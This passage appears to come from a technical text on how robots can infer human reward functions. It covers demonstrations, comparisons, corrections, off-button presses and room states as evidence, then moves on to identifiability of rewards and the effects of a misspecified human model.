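| 2 | −6 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

With β = 1, the probability that the penalty is 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 0.89. With β = 0.1, it rises only to about 0.57, because such an erratic walker would often go round the rug even if they didn't mind crossing it.

The robot also learns more when the person gives something up, here by taking extra steps. If both routes were the same length, a person with no objection to the rug would go round it half the time, and the posterior at β = 1 would be only about 0.67.

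### Options and what they stand for

The same calculation works for much more than walking. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human behaviour as a choice, often an unconscious one, from a set of options. Their general formula is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / (sum over all options c′ in C of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))))

Here r is a candidate reward function, c is what the person did, and C is the set of options the person chose from. A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't directly score a sentence or a push. The grounding function ψ (psi) therefore turns each option into robot behaviour. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

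| Human behaviour | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The chosen trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | All the trajectories that comply with it |
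| Praise or punishment | Praise and punishment | What the robot did (praise) or what the person expected (punishment) |
| Off button | Pressing it and leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | All the past human behaviour that would have led to it |

Inverse reward design also fits the formula, with the possible proxies as options and the behaviour each produces in training as its grounding.

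Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for good enough. The robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many probability distributions have that average shortfall, and the one with the highest entropy is the Boltzmann distribution. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. When two options are 4 points apart, a person with β = 1 loses about 0.07 points on average, and a person with β = 0.1 loses about 1.6. The formula therefore adds no further assumptions about the person, but people's actual errors may not be this unsystematic.

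### Demonstrations and comparisons

A robot that infers a penalty for rug cells from a demonstrated walk can plan a new route when the family moves the rug, which it couldn't do if it only copied the walk. It learns about every feature on which the demonstrated trajectory differs from the alternatives. In Jeon and colleagues' example grid world, one demonstration shows that walking on the rug is bad, that dirtying it is bad and that reaching the goal is good, since the person could also have stopped short of the goal. These inferences depend on the robot's guess about which options the person was choosing between. If the person didn't know about the direct route across the rug, taking another route doesn't reveal any dislike of the rug.

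In a comparison, the robot knows the options because it presented them. The formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)))

The probability that the person picks an option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time if its reward is 1 point higher and 98% of the time if it is 4 points higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer divides the possible weights into those that favour the chosen option and those that favour the other, and makes the first group more likely.

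Both options in a comparison may be terrible, so the winner isn't necessarily good behaviour. A comparison also gives no information about anything the options have in common. In the same grid world, the robot can learn about the rug, but not the goal, from a comparison between two routes that both end at the goal.

### Corrections and instructions

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a vase, and its owner pushes the arm further away from the vase. Jeon and colleagues note that in most earlier work on corrections, the push changed the robot's trajectory but not its reward function, so the arm would pass just as close on the next trip. To learn from the push, the robot infers which trajectory the push indicates. It keeps the start and end of the movement fixed, makes the path go through the position to which the owner pushed the arm, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original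 plan. It measures closeness in a way that links each moment to its neighbours, so the whole path bends smoothly without a spike.

The options are all the pushes the owner could have given, so the size of the push is also evidence. A push of 10 cm suggests that 5 cm would have been too little and that 20 cm wasn't worth the longer path. A simpler method compares only the original trajectory with the improved one, which loses the information about size. Neither method shows how much the owner cares about the cup's arrival, because the arm is still heading to the same place after every available push.

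Instructions are hard to learn from because they leave so much out. A robot told to "stay off the rug" could comply by going around it or by not moving at all, and a literal interpretation gives it no reason to prefer either. But an owner who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so.

Suppose the detour is worth 3 points if the owner wants a delivery and −3 if the owner would rather the robot stayed put. Standing still is worth 0 to both kinds of owner. The owner could say "Stay off the rug", which allows both actions, or "Stay where you are", which allows only standing still. The first instruction is worth 1.5 on average to an owner who wants the delivery and −1.5 to one who doesn't. With β = 1, the owner who wants the delivery gives the first instruction with probability 0.82, and the other owner gives it with probability 0.18. If the robot started with even odds, hearing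 "Stay off the rug" makes it 82% sure that it should make the delivery, even though the owner never mentioned one. Inverse reward design interprets proxies in the same pragmatic way. In practice, it is harder to work out which trajectories comply with an instruction.

### Praise, punishment and the off button

In experiments cited by Jeon and colleagues, people praised or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Praise therefore suggests that the robot's behaviour was better than the person expected, and punishment that it was worse. A robot that simply counts praise as a reward of +1 and punishment as −1 can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it used to cross three rug cells, now crosses one, and is praised for the improvement. It would count the praise as a point for crossing one cell, which gives it a reason to keep doing so. If someone instead expects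 the robot to take the detour and scolds it for crossing the rug, the two options have the same scores as in the walking example, and the probability of a rug penalty again rises to 0.89. However, the robot usually can't observe what the person expected.

Pressing the off button is also evidence about what the person wants. A robot that treated it only as a command to stop would repeat its mistake when someone switched it on again. Under the formula, the person chose between two trajectories, stopping here for the rest of the run and finishing the plan. Suppose the robot is about to cross the three rug cells, reaching the other side is worth 5 points, and stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is then worth 5 if the person doesn't mind the rug and −1 if the penalty is 2 per cell. With β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.007 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a press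 makes the robot 99% sure of the penalty.

It can be this sure only because the rug penalty was the only thing it was unsure about. If it were also unsure whether the person wanted the delivery, the button press would support both explanations.

The timing of a button press is informative too. In *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), the robot keeps a running total of how much worse its actions have been than the best available ones, with older mistakes counting for less. The higher this total, the more likely the person is to stop the robot at any given step. A stop soon after the robot turned towards the rug therefore counts against that turn more than against anything it did earlier.

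### The state of a room

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives an algorithm for learning from evidence such as the intact vase in the hall. For each candidate reward, the robot works out how a person with that reward would probably have behaved over some period, and adds up the probabilities of all the possible pasts that would have left the hall as it is now. It then looks for the reward that makes this total largest.

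Suppose the owner must either step around the vase, losing 1 point, or walk straight on and break it. With β = 1, an owner who doesn't care about the vase steps around it 27% of the time, so it has about a two in a million chance of surviving ten walks. An owner who would lose 10 points if it broke steps around it more than 99.9% of the time, so it would almost certainly survive all ten. If the robot starts with even odds that the owner cares, finding the vase intact after one walk makes it 79% sure, and finding it intact after ten makes it more than 99.999% sure.

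The effort it took to keep the room as it is gives evidence of what its owner wants. Dust on a vase shows very little, because it gathers either way. But a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wants apples, because someone had to pick them. A robot that treated the room only as a place to work in would miss this evidence.

The method fails where the owner had no real opportunity to change things. If the vase stands well away from the owner's usual paths, it would have survived whether or not the owner cared about it, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding it intact. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out this limitation in one of their test environments. Their algorithm also needs to know how the world works in order to simulate the past, and they ran it only in small grid worlds.

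Another difficulty is that a room can be in a state its owner doesn't like. Someone who asks a robot to tidy a messy room wants it to change, but the mess suggests tidiness isn't worth much effort to them. Ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask. In their experiments, Shah and Krasheninnikov simply add the inferred reward to the written one, with a weight the designer has to choose.

### Multiplying signals together

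Since every signal now has a probability under every candidate reward, a robot can multiply these probabilities, as independent reward design does with proxies:

P(c₁, c₂, … | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × …

Each factor has its own options, grounding and β. In the rug example, the walk multiplies the odds in favour of a penalty by about 8.2. If the same person later sees videos of the two routes and prefers the detour, with β = 1 again, the odds rise to about 68 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. If the person answers carelessly, with β = 0.1, the comparison raises the probability only from 0.89 to 0.92. The robot needs a value of β for the demonstration and another for the comparison, but it doesn't need a separate rule for weighing one against the other.

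As with proxies, this assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, which means that once the robot knows what the person wants, one signal doesn't help predict another. If the person chose the detour both times because they wrongly believed the rug was wet, the robot would count one false belief as two pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues give an example of different kinds of signals complementing each other. A simulated robot arm must balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table, and it starts with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy reward that works in two training environments rules out many of them, but some of the rest still produce bad movements in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates produce correct movements in all four environments.

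A robot can also choose what to ask for. In further simulations on 25-by-25 grids, Jeon and colleagues let it request either a demonstration or a comparison, depending on which it expected to rule out more candidate reward functions. Demonstrations were better at first and comparisons later. A single demonstration indicates that the person prefers one route to a huge number of alternatives, so it rules out many candidates. After a few demonstrations, the remaining candidates mostly have the same best route, and demonstrating that route again can't distinguish between them. A comparison still can, because it may involve two routes that nobody would choose to demonstrate.

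### The choice of how to intervene

When people can respond in several ways, the response they choose is a further signal of what they want. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) gives the example of a person who may well turn a robot off immediately if it is about to do something disastrous, but may try to correct it if the mistake is less serious.

Suppose a delivery is worth either 5 points or 1, with equal probability, and the detour around the rug costs 2. The owner pushes the robot onto the detour. This is evidence that the delivery is valuable, because the owner could have switched the robot off for a score of 0. The push is worth 3 if the delivery is valuable and −1 if it isn't, so with β = 1 for this choice, the probability that the delivery is valuable rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Without the option of switching the robot off, the push would give no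 information about the delivery's value, since every push leads to the same destination.

Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people and a robot crossing a grid with lava. On one map, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better response. A robot that took this into account became more confident that lava is bad. On another map, a correction was better, and the robot learned more about how important it was to reach the goal. This robot performed better in new environments than one that considered only the correction or the switch-off itself.

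The gain depends on people choosing sensibly which type of feedback to give. When the simulated person picked a type at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did considerably worse. A real person may, for example, press the off button only because it is nearest. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if a person seems bad at choosing among types of feedback, it is safer to ignore which type they chose.

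### Experiments on combining feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. The types were comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and preferences between such groups. For each type, they trained reward models on about 10,000 examples and then trained agents to maximise the learned rewards.

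Comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, had no clear advantage. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally worked best and were the least sensitive to noise, while demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. The result for descriptions is of limited practical use because the program computed each one by averaging the true rewards in a group. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't easily supply 10,000 such numbers.

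They combined the feedback types by averaging the predictions of the six separate reward models. This matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d. In a smaller preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, every pair that excluded corrections, the worst-performing type, did better than either type alone. A poor model can make the average worse than a good model alone, and averaging offers no principled way to reconcile rewards on different scales.

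Baur and colleagues instead infer a single reward function from all the feedback. One neural network estimates the reward of each state and action along with its uncertainty, and each type of feedback has its own probability formula. Training adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The experiments used simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. A score of 100 represents an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 represents an agent that acts at random.

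The main experiment used a fixed amount of each type of feedback. A grid world, for example, had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops, so the combination of all four used 385 pieces of feedback, while ratings alone used 64. In a second experiment, every method had the same total, which was 256 pieces for LunarLander and 64 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Best single type, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single type, equal totals | All four, equal totals |
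|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

With a fixed amount of each type of feedback, all four types together beat the best single type in every grid world, but not in LunarLander, where demonstrations alone did best. When the total amount of feedback was kept equal, the advantage in the grid worlds disappeared. Those results are noisy, with many standard errors around 10 points, but in the grid with a trap, the four types together fell too far behind the best single type for chance to explain. A well-chosen pair could still help a lot, as in the grid with a cliff, where demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1. Extra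 types of feedback are therefore worth using when they take no extra effort to collect, as is often true of stops and corrections. When each piece takes someone's time, it may be better to collect one or two informative types.

Joint inference beat averaging in tests by Baur and colleagues. With fixed amounts of feedback, the joint method scored 100.0 in the grid with a cliff and 93.5 in LunarLander, while separately trained models that were averaged afterwards scored 54.9 and 59.9. This suggests that the mixed results of Metz and colleagues were due more to averaging than to the feedback.

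Baur and colleagues also made one type of feedback much less reliable than the method assumed. In the grids with a cliff and with sparse rewards, the combination kept at least 90% of its score when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops. When it was demonstrations, the score fell to 38.1 and 50.0, although only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. The method assumed β = 10 for a demonstrator whose true β was 0.1, and when a robot multiplies probabilities, one signal with a greatly overestimated β can outweigh hundreds of sound ones.

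## What unlimited data would still leave undecided

If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, a robot could watch that behaviour forever without learning which is true. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. To isolate this problem, suppose the human model is correct and the robot knows β. If the robot also had to infer how rational the person is, even more possibilities would remain.

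### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that watching an optimal person in more environments never rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward fits any behaviour. Optimal behaviour also cannot reveal the units of the reward. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same behaviour. Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

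A person who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more. If β is known, the robot can rule out the zero reward, which would make choices random, and work out the scale, because doubling every reward would make mistakes less frequent. Adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't affect the person's choices, provided those choices don't affect how long the task lasts.

Another change that leaves behaviour as it was is potential shaping:

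R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. The potential Φ (phi) can be any number in each state, but must be 0 where the task ends. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the hall has a potential of 10 and every other room 0. A robot that rolls from the study into the hall gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 extra points, then loses 10 when it goes on to the kitchen. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. The gains and losses also cancel if the robot stays longer in the hall, because it loses a point for each extra step there.

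In general, shaping changes the return by −Φ(starting state) whatever the robot does afterwards, so it can't change which policy is best. The person's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether they like being in the hall or only like where it leads.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures how much freedom remains in the reward function when the policy is fully known. It studies entropy-regularised agents, which maximise their return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, and so choose in much the same way as a Boltzmann-rational person. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In a house with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 3 independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all, which leaves 100 numbers free.

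### When the ambiguity is harmless

Often the robot doesn't need to know which reward function is the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. With unlimited data, the robot can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member it is. This is harmless if every member leads to the same answer to the question the robot needs to settle. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that reward R would produce and g(R) is the answer, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must always imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

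Potential shaping is harmless when working out how to get to the kitchen, but not when working out whether the person enjoys the hall.

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for many kinds of data. The table lists five of these kinds and shows whether each is enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from.

| Unlimited data | What remains undecided | Enough for the best policy? |
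|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every equally good action | Everything except which actions are best in each state | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
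| Boltzmann comparisons that include parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons that include parts of trajectories | In some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |

Optimal behaviour identifies the best policy, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in all but the most trivial environments it doesn't determine how the other policies rank. The ranking matters if training falls short of the best policy and the robot has to use another. Boltzmann-rational behaviour does determine the whole ranking, because how often the person makes each mistake shows how bad they think it is.

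Errors in comparisons also help, because they show how much more one option is worth than another. Suppose a person with β = 1 can choose between taking a single step and taking none, which is worth 0. If they choose the step 73% of the time, its reward must be about 1. A person who never erred would choose it every time, whether it was worth 1 point or 100. A robot that learned from such a person might know that they prefer a large prize to a small one and a small one to nothing. But to choose between a guaranteed small prize and a 50% chance of the large one, it must know whether the large prize is worth more than twice as much. It could find out by asking the person to compare gambles.

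Noisy answers have an advantage only if the errors have exactly the Boltzmann form and the person answers each question many times. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions, and real answers won't fully meet either.

### When the environment changes

A laundry chute has a loose flap that drops clothes into one of two baskets with equal chance. The owner can use the chute or carry the laundry downstairs, which costs 1 point. The robot considers two reward functions:

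| | First basket | Second basket | Average with loose flap | Chute after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | +10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Under both rewards, the chute is worth 0 on average and carrying the laundry is worth −1. With β = 1, the owner uses the chute 73% of the time in either case, so the robot can't tell A from B. For now it doesn't need to, since the chute is the better choice under both.

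Then someone repairs the flap, and the laundry always lands in the second basket. The two rewards now differ by 10 points for the same action. If B is the true reward and the robot has learned A, it will keep using the chute and lose 9 points per load compared with carrying the laundry. The ambiguity was harmless in training but now causes losses because the environment changed.

Skalse and colleagues call the difference between A and B a redistribution over next states. Such a redistribution can change the reward for each outcome of an action as long as the average over the outcomes stays the same. The average depends on the probabilities in the training environment, so if those probabilities change, reward functions that had the same average in training may have different ones.

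Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny change in the probabilities can have this effect. Suppose the repair only moves the odds from 50:50 to 49:51. Rewards of +500 and −500 average 0 before the repair and −10 after it. This is a worst case that needs very large rewards that cancel. If every reward is between −10 and 10, the same repair changes the average by at most 0.2. A sensible prior can therefore protect the robot against small changes, but not against a chute that always drops the laundry into the second basket.

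Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem for potential shaping. In the hall example, a robot that discounts at 0.5 instead of 0.9 still gains 9 extra points on entering the hall, but it now loses only 10 × 0.5 = 5 on leaving. Passing through the hall therefore earns it 4 points that aren't in the true reward, and it may make a detour to collect them.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action avoids redistribution, because the robot then has a single number for using the chute and no separate numbers for where the laundry lands. But if the owner cares which basket the laundry lands in, that number will be wrong after the repair. Treating "laundry in the second basket" as a state with its own reward doesn't solve the problem, because the owner's use of the chute still depends only on the average over the two baskets.

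Comparisons work better here. Before the repair, the loose flap makes both outcomes possible, so the robot could show the owner the laundry in each basket and ask which they prefer. But if an outcome can't occur in training, like meeting lava in Lavaland, none of the data in the table reveal its reward.

### Watching the same person in several environments

If the robot watches the owner both before and after the repair, it can tell A from B without asking. It can learn the average value of the two baskets from the first period and the value of the second basket from the second period, then use both to work out the value of the first basket. With three baskets, it would need a third set of odds.

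Amin and Singh illustrate the same idea with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Square x may be the only rewarding one, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward. An experimenter can move the walls to test whether the agent will go to y when x is far away. In the example, it does so when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

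They also show how few environments are enough if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The method assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best state. A similar series of rounds finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30% chance of the best state, the present state's reward is 30% of the way from worst to best.

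No amount of behaviour in a single environment guarantees an answer. By varying the environment, the experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control over a real environment, so they also tested a version in which the experimenter can only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The agents were simulated and always acted optimally. With a single maze, the estimated rewards were off by more than 5 points on at least one square, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27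 points, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. They again assume entropy-regularised agents and a reward that depends only on the state and action. In the house with 100 states and 4 actions, each environment leaves 100 state values unknown, or 200 in total. Because the reward is the same in both environments, there is one equation for each combination of state and action, or 400 in total. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Changing the discount factor can sometimes make them different enough.

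*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to tell when two environments are too similar to identify the true reward. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, that wrong reward fits the behaviour in both. Even if no potentials do this exactly, some may come close. Small errors in estimating the person's policy can then cause large errors in the inferred reward, so two very similar environments are of little practical use.

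This result is consistent with the proof that behaviour in one environment guarantees nothing in another, because Cao and colleagues use data from two environments and assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state, which rules out redistribution.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take a person's time, so it helps to know which environments are worth demonstrating in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can choose from a fixed list of environments. These environments have the same states, actions and reward but differ in what the actions do. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

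The method first goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then works out how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where behaviour responds most to the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. An unlisted environment may have an additional loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. Only adding a different environment can address this loss.

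One experiment used lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The rewards learned after 100 demonstrations were then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" lists, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly varied" lists some were much more unusual than others.

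| How the method chose environments | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| In turn, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Always in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were evenly varied, most of the benefit came from using more than one, and how the method chose among them hardly mattered. Choosing carefully helped more when the list of environments was uneven, but made no difference when they all revealed the same information about the reward.

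The advantage was larger on lists of 100 random mazes. Choosing the most informative maze from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The two-phase method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so the first phase, which the proof requires, slowed learning in practice.

The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same. A robot can therefore learn something about what a person wants by watching how they act when they can't get it.

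The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that it depends only on the state and action, and that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known degree of randomness. The simulated demonstrators in the experiments met these conditions exactly. For a demonstrator who departs from the assumed model, Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator's behaviour is under that model.

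## When the model of human behaviour is mistaken

All of these methods rely on a model of human behaviour to infer what a person wants from what the person does. People procrastinate, misjudge odds, overlook options and improve with practice, so any model simple enough to use will be partly wrong. But a robot still needs one, because behaviour alone is compatible with every possible reward.

### One choice, three explanations

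A person picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. At least three combinations explain the choice of chocolate:

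| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for vanilla | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Chocolate |
| Self-defeating: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Vanilla |
| Automaton: picks chocolate whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help here, though it can resolve some kinds of ambiguity when the robot knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the three explanations still fit equally well.

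Any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about how badly an agent can do when it knows nothing about the reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. The robot can't use the observed behaviour to rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

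To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of the behaviour under each reward, which depends on how likely it considers each planner. If it thinks the person is equally likely to be rational or self-defeating, it learns nothing about which flavour they like from seeing them choose chocolate. If it thinks the person is 99% likely to be rational and 1% likely to be self-defeating, seeing that choice once makes it 99% sure that they like chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

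### Why simpler explanations are no better

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rational chocolate-lover seems a simpler explanation than someone who always defeats their own purposes. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.

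Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three bad explanations come close to this minimum, however complicated the person's behaviour is:

- The person is an automaton who follows the policy and has a reward of zero everywhere.
- The person gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
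- The person gets −1 point for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of the policy. The second assumes that people want the results of their mistakes. If someone oversleeps and misses a train, it implies that they wanted to miss it, and a robot that believed this would have no reason to wake them.

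An explanation that people would accept has to separate wishes from mistakes, and doing so probably takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't settle such questions, and people disagree about them. Psychologists have found that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and that a person's judgement can change after they hear an argument.

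Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, since they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their argument about the opposite reward is firmer and works even if the reasonable explanation is the simplest. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives the robot almost no reason to prefer what the person wants to its exact opposite.

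These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the reasonable explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Choosing the shortest program in that language would give the right answer, but the programmer would already have to know the reasonable explanation to design it. For any two languages, the difference in program length has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large for some pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages with short programs for basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

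Counting an explanation's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because a bad explanation can meet that requirement by treating the person as an automaton in some situations and as someone who wants whatever they do in the others.

### What the robot has to assume

The robot therefore needs beliefs that it can't derive from observation, either about which rewards are likely or about what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one example, since it rules out both the self-defeating person and the automaton. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity.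 They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would let a robot infer the rest.

Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. Her call fits both motives, though they imply opposite rewards. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew what each part of it represented. Working that out for a human brain would require further assumptions.

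### Which errors a model can tolerate

A robot has to assume something about how people behave, so it matters how much harm a partly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot with unlimited data. The person behaves according to one rule, and the robot looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour under a different rule. They ask whether the learned reward leads to the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

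| Robot's model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about human behaviour in many ways and still find the best policy, which is enough if that is all it needs. For example, a person might take the best of three routes 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, even though one of those two is much worse than the other. The robot would wrongly conclude that the two inferior routes are equally good, but it would still identify the best one. But if the person usually takes an inferior route out of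 habit, the robot mistakes the habit for a preference and identifies the wrong route as best.

With unlimited feedback of one kind, a wrong β only changes the scale of the learned reward. If the true value is 1 and the robot assumes 2, it infers rewards half as large as the real ones, which doesn't affect the order of any two policies. A wrong β can do serious damage when data is limited or combines several kinds of feedback.

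None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in the 2023 paper that it would give one.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in a learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. If the robot's discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

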